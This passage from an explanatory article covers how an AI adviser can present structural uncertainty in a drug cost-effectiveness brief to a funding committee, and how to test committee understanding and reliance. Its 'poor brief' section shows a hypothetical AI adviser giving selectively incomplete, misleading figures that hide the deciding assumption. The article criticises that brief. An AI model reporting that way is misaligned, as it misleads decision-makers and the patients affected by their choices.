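> | Effect lasts for life | £20,000 | +£10,000 | 50% |
> | Effect fades | £33,333 | −£2,000 | 30% |
> | Effect stops with the trial | £50,000 | −£8,000 | 20% |
>
> Six specialists gave the weights before they saw any costs. Their estimates for a lifelong effect ran from 40% to 60%. The 31% and 58% apply if the remaining weight stays split 3 to 2 between the other two assumptions.
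>
> **What the models leave out.** All three models rely on one trial, and none includes the cost of monitoring patients afterwards. The drug would miss £30,000 if NHS patients gained about 13% less than the models predict, or if monitoring cost more than £2,800 per patient.
>
> **What more evidence would be worth.** Learning which assumption is right would be worth up to £11 million for the 5,000 patients expected over five years. A £2 million follow-up study could show within two years whether the effect stops with the trial.
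>
> **Suggested action.** At £30,000, the committee could approve the drug now, run the study, and stop paying for the drug if the study shows that its effect stopped with the trial. At £25,000, it could wait for the study or negotiate a discount of more than £1,000 per patient.
>
> An AI adviser prepared this page after running 500 versions of the model, all listed in the appendix.

### A poor brief from the same figures

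An adviser that reported only model A could write a shorter brief, and every figure in it would be correct for that model:

> The model estimates that the drug costs £20,000 per QALY, below the £30,000 threshold. The drug is 98% likely to be cost-effective, with a 95% interval for net benefit of +£200 to +£19,800 per patient. Perfect information would be worth only £0.2 million, so further research is not a priority. The appendix contains scenario analyses. We recommend approval.

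| Line in the poor brief | What a reader can't see |
|---|---|
| £20,000 per QALY | This holds only if the effect lasts for life. The weighted average is £26,316. |
| 98% likely to be cost-effective | The 98% takes a lifelong effect for granted. Across all three models the figure is 60%. |
| Interval of +£200 to +£19,800 | The interval covers doubt about the inputs to one model. The average result is −£8,000 if the effect stops with the trial. |
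| Scenarios in the appendix | Two of the three assumptions would lead the committee to refuse the drug at £30,000. |
| Perfect information worth £0.2 million | With all three models, it is worth £13 million. |
| "Subject to uncertainty" | A member can't tell which assumption to ask a specialist about. |
| Approve | At £25,000, approval without a study loses an expected £5 million. |

At £30,000 both briefs lead the committee to approve the drug, so a test based only on that vote would score them equally. The briefs differ at £25,000 and after approval, because the poor one gives the committee no reason to run the study, which would add £2.8 million after its own cost, or to check in later years whether the effect has lasted.

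### Reasons for the order and length

The headline number comes first because the committee must compare it with a threshold, and the structural choice comes next because readers may not read further. For *A multi-stakeholder survey on communicating cost-effectiveness uncertainties to stakeholders*, Versteeg, Goettsch and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who use the reports of the US Institute for Clinical and Economic Review. Sixteen of 18 respondents found the institute's sensitivity analyses clear, but only nine of 17 found its structural and parameter assumptions clear. Several wanted those assumptions in the executive summary, where some readers stop.

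One survey respondent wanted the institute to begin with the uncertainties instead of its main estimate. That order would suit a general discussion better than a threshold decision. The survey invitation went to 8,834 newsletter subscribers but drew only 34 complete responses, and most respondents knew cost-effectiveness analysis very well.

The evidence is better for putting the assumption in the same sentence as the number. *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?* (Petkovic, Welch and colleagues, 2018) reviewed six randomised trials of summaries. In one, guideline panel members answered questions about time frames better when the time frame was in the table itself rather than only in a footnote.

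Some evidence also supports the headline number and the comparison table. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US government officials to value public programmes. When a programme had 10% more impact, officials valued it only about 3.3% more. Two aids, showing programmes side by side and combining several features of their impact into one figure, raised that increase to about 5.3%.

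The one-page limit rests mostly on judgement. Opiyo, Shepperd and colleagues (2013) tested summaries on a panel writing national guidelines for newborn care in Kenya (*Comparison of Alternative Evidence Summary and Presentation Formats in Clinical Guideline Development*). For each topic, members received a full systematic review, the review with a summary table, or a package that began with a short summary. They rated the package about half a point clearer than the review alone on a five-point scale. But they answered 62% of questions correctly with the package and 70% with the review alone, a difference that chance could explain. Petkovic and colleagues reviewed six trials of summaries, only two of which measured whether policymakers used the evidence. In those two, the summaries made little or no difference.

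So a short page may be more pleasant to read without being better understood, and its content matters more than its length. In another trial in the same review, redesigned summary tables raised the share of correct answers on two questions by more than 60 percentage points. The new tables gave the difference in risk directly and included a column describing what happens. In the Kenyan panel, three-quarters of members could not calculate a risk ratio, so the writer of the brief should do the arithmetic for its readers.

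Grimm and colleagues made similar choices for their risk table. They left out minor uncertainties to avoid overloading readers, and the people they consulted preferred the value of information stated for the whole patient population rather than per patient, so the brief gives £11 million rather than £2,200 per patient. The probability of being cost-effective (60%), which NICE asks for, goes in the appendix, away from the 50% and the 31%.

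Experiments also support giving a cut-off and keeping a best estimate beside the range. Only reasoning supports including the source of the weights, the suggested action and the paragraph on what the models leave out. No trial has tested the whole page.

### Testing whether members understand it

Asking members whether a brief is clear won't show whether they understood it, as the Kenyan trial demonstrates. Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) tested understanding with questions that had right answers in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding*. They gave American and Norwegian adults a summary of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents Covid, and varied how the summary expressed uncertainty. Plain wording increased the share who understood how uncertain the benefit was, from 21% to 37% in the United States and from 42% to 53% in Norway.

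Readers found the margin of error much harder to understand. Between 21% and 36% of those who saw it could pick the statement that matched it, compared with at most 4% of those who didn't. A committee knows more than the public about such figures, but an adviser shouldn't assume that members understand a range just because the brief includes one.

Members should answer questions like these with the brief in front of them, as they would in a meeting.

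| Question | Correct answer | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Which assumption do the specialists think most likely? | The effect lasts for life | Taking the middle result as the best guess |
| You think there is a 40% chance of a lifelong effect. Does the drug meet £30,000? | Yes, because 40% is above 31% | Using 50% as a pass mark |
| Does it meet £25,000? | No, because 40% is below 58% | Forgetting that the cut-off depends on the threshold |
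| Where does the 50% come from? | Six specialists' judgement | Taking it for a count of past drugs |
| Monitoring turns out to cost £3,000 per patient. Does the drug still meet £30,000? | No | Overlooking what the models omit |
| What happens if the study shows that the effect stopped with the trial? | The NHS stops paying | Treating approval as permanent |

A first test can be small. Holst and colleagues tried early drafts on seven people, then revised the drafts. If a third of readers would make a particular mistake, there is a 94% chance that at least one of seven will make it.

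### Measuring reliance

Members can understand a brief and still follow it at the wrong times. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. Newer studies look at whether people change their minds. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

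All these measures are based on how a decision turned out. If a committee approves the invented drug at £30,000 and the effect then stops, the approval counts as over-reliance, even though it was the right decision on the evidence available.

A single success rate can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI was right in 75% of cases, and appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when the researchers added explanations and more detailed advice. But it rose only because people followed the AI more often. They were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

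Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate following the AI too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's answer, then chooses the answer with the higher expected payoff. The calculation uses four scores:

- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is higher.
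- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- The matched benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score when it must follow the AI as often as the real person did, but can choose the best cases for doing so.
- The actual score is what the person achieved.

reliance loss = (benchmark − matched benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (matched benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

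Suppose a committee initially disagrees with its adviser on 100 drugs, and exactly one of them is right each time. The adviser is right on 80% of the 50 drugs with long follow-up and 40% of the 50 with short follow-up. Always following the adviser gives a baseline of 60 correct decisions on average. An ideal committee would follow the adviser only on the drugs with long follow-up, keep its own view on the rest, and average 70.

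| | Committee 1 | Committee 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the adviser, long follow-up | 40 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Followed the adviser, short follow-up | 10 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 62 | 62 |
| Matched benchmark | 70 | 62 |
| Reliance loss | 0% | 80% |
| Discrimination loss | 80% | 0% |

Both committees get 62 decisions right, but they need different help. Committee 1 follows the adviser the right number of times but on some of the wrong drugs, so its brief should make the length of follow-up more obvious. Committee 2 follows the adviser far too often, and seeing the adviser's record on drugs with short follow-up might make members more cautious. For a real committee, the scores should be in pounds of net benefit, because a wrong decision costs little when a drug is close to the threshold.

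Guo and colleagues recalculated the results of three earlier experiments. In one on law-school test questions, people followed the AI too often, as the original researchers had said, but most of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In one on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice lost less from following it too often or too rarely (reliance loss) but slightly more from misjudging when to follow it (discrimination loss). Writing down a private view first may therefore correct how often committee members follow an adviser without helping them judge when to follow it.

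The method assumes a choice between two answers, but a committee can also restrict a drug or negotiate its price. The method also needs many cases. When every case is different, researchers can't calculate the benchmark exactly and have to estimate upper and lower limits for it.

### A trial of two briefs

Researchers can test briefs by giving different ones to different groups and comparing the groups' decisions. The right decision is rarely known for real drugs, so researchers can use simulated ones. They choose how long each drug's effect lasts, simulate a three-year trial and give the adviser only the trial data. Because they chose how long the effect lasts, they know which decision was right.

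One group would get the full one-page brief, and the other would get the summary that the committee normally receives. Comparing the full brief with the poor one above would prove little, because almost any honest summary should beat the poor one. Each participant would read the evidence on 12 drugs and decide on each, then see the brief or summary and decide again. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a decision before seeing the AI's advice.

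The evidence must contain clues to the adviser's mistakes, such as longer follow-up of a similar drug, or nobody can tell which headline numbers to doubt. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from the people's answers. Researchers should calculate the baseline and the benchmark before recruiting anyone, and change the cases if the two are close.

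The main outcome would be the share of correct decisions after seeing the brief. The adviser's number should support the right decision for six drugs and the wrong one for the other six, and three drugs in each group should be worth funding. Copying the adviser every time, ignoring it every time and approving everything would all score 50%, so only better judgement could raise the score.

Including extra errors in the test set makes the adviser less accurate than a committee should expect. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), an experiment on skin cancer screening, instead set the share of cancers at 25% to roughly match real life. It also tested each format on different people. The trial of briefs should do the same, because someone who has learned to look for a switching value may keep looking for one when reading another format. The researchers should tell participants that the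 set contains more errors than usual and give the answers only at the end. They can reweight the cases to a realistic error rate when they calculate the two losses.

The size of the gains in published studies suggests how many people the trial needs. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reported a gain of five points, but it came from people following the AI more, which wouldn't help here. Plain wording raised understanding by more than 10 points in both trials by Holst and colleagues, but understanding a page is probably easier than deciding well from it. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect when 421 people guessed house prices. Highlighting where the AI had information that people lacked cut their errors by 6.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a standard explanation.

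A gain of five points, from 60% to 65%, is therefore a reasonable middle figure to plan for. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs

decisions per group = 7.84 × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35] ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,470

If each person makes 12 decisions and every decision is independent, that is about 122 people per group. But some people decide better than others. If those differences account for 5% of the variation, the number rises by 55%, to about 190 per group or 380 in total. Holst and colleagues could use the answers of only three-quarters of their American participants, so the researchers should recruit about 500.

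Finding 500 committee members would be very hard, so most participants would be health economists, pharmacists and doctors. Officials do take part in such experiments. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact* describes one with 192 US federal employees from 22 agencies. The Kenyan trial had only 70 people, and its designers planned to detect a difference of 40 percentage points. A comprehension test could detect a gap that large, such as 30% against 70% correct, with about 25 committee members per group.

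The researchers should randomise people separately within each profession, as the Kenyan trial did. They should also include the most experienced members. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, a team's skill at answering questions did not predict how well it used AI, and some of the strongest teams ignored good advice. Committees decide as groups, so a later trial should test groups. With three people per group and the same assumptions, that trial would need about 1,140 people, which is a good reason to test individuals first.

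### A checklist for judging a brief

- Does the sentence with the headline number also give the assumption behind it?
- Does the brief name the choice that decides the result, and the value at which the decision changes at each threshold the committee might use?
- Does each scenario have a name that describes its assumption, and a weight if there is a defensible one?
- Can a reader see who gave the weights, how far they disagreed and whether they had seen the costs?
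- Do the probability of being cost-effective and the value of more evidence cover all the plausible models?
- Does the brief list what the models leave out, and how large an omission would change the decision?
- If the brief recommends a study, does it give the cost, the date and the result that would end funding?
- Have people who didn't write the brief answered questions about it correctly?
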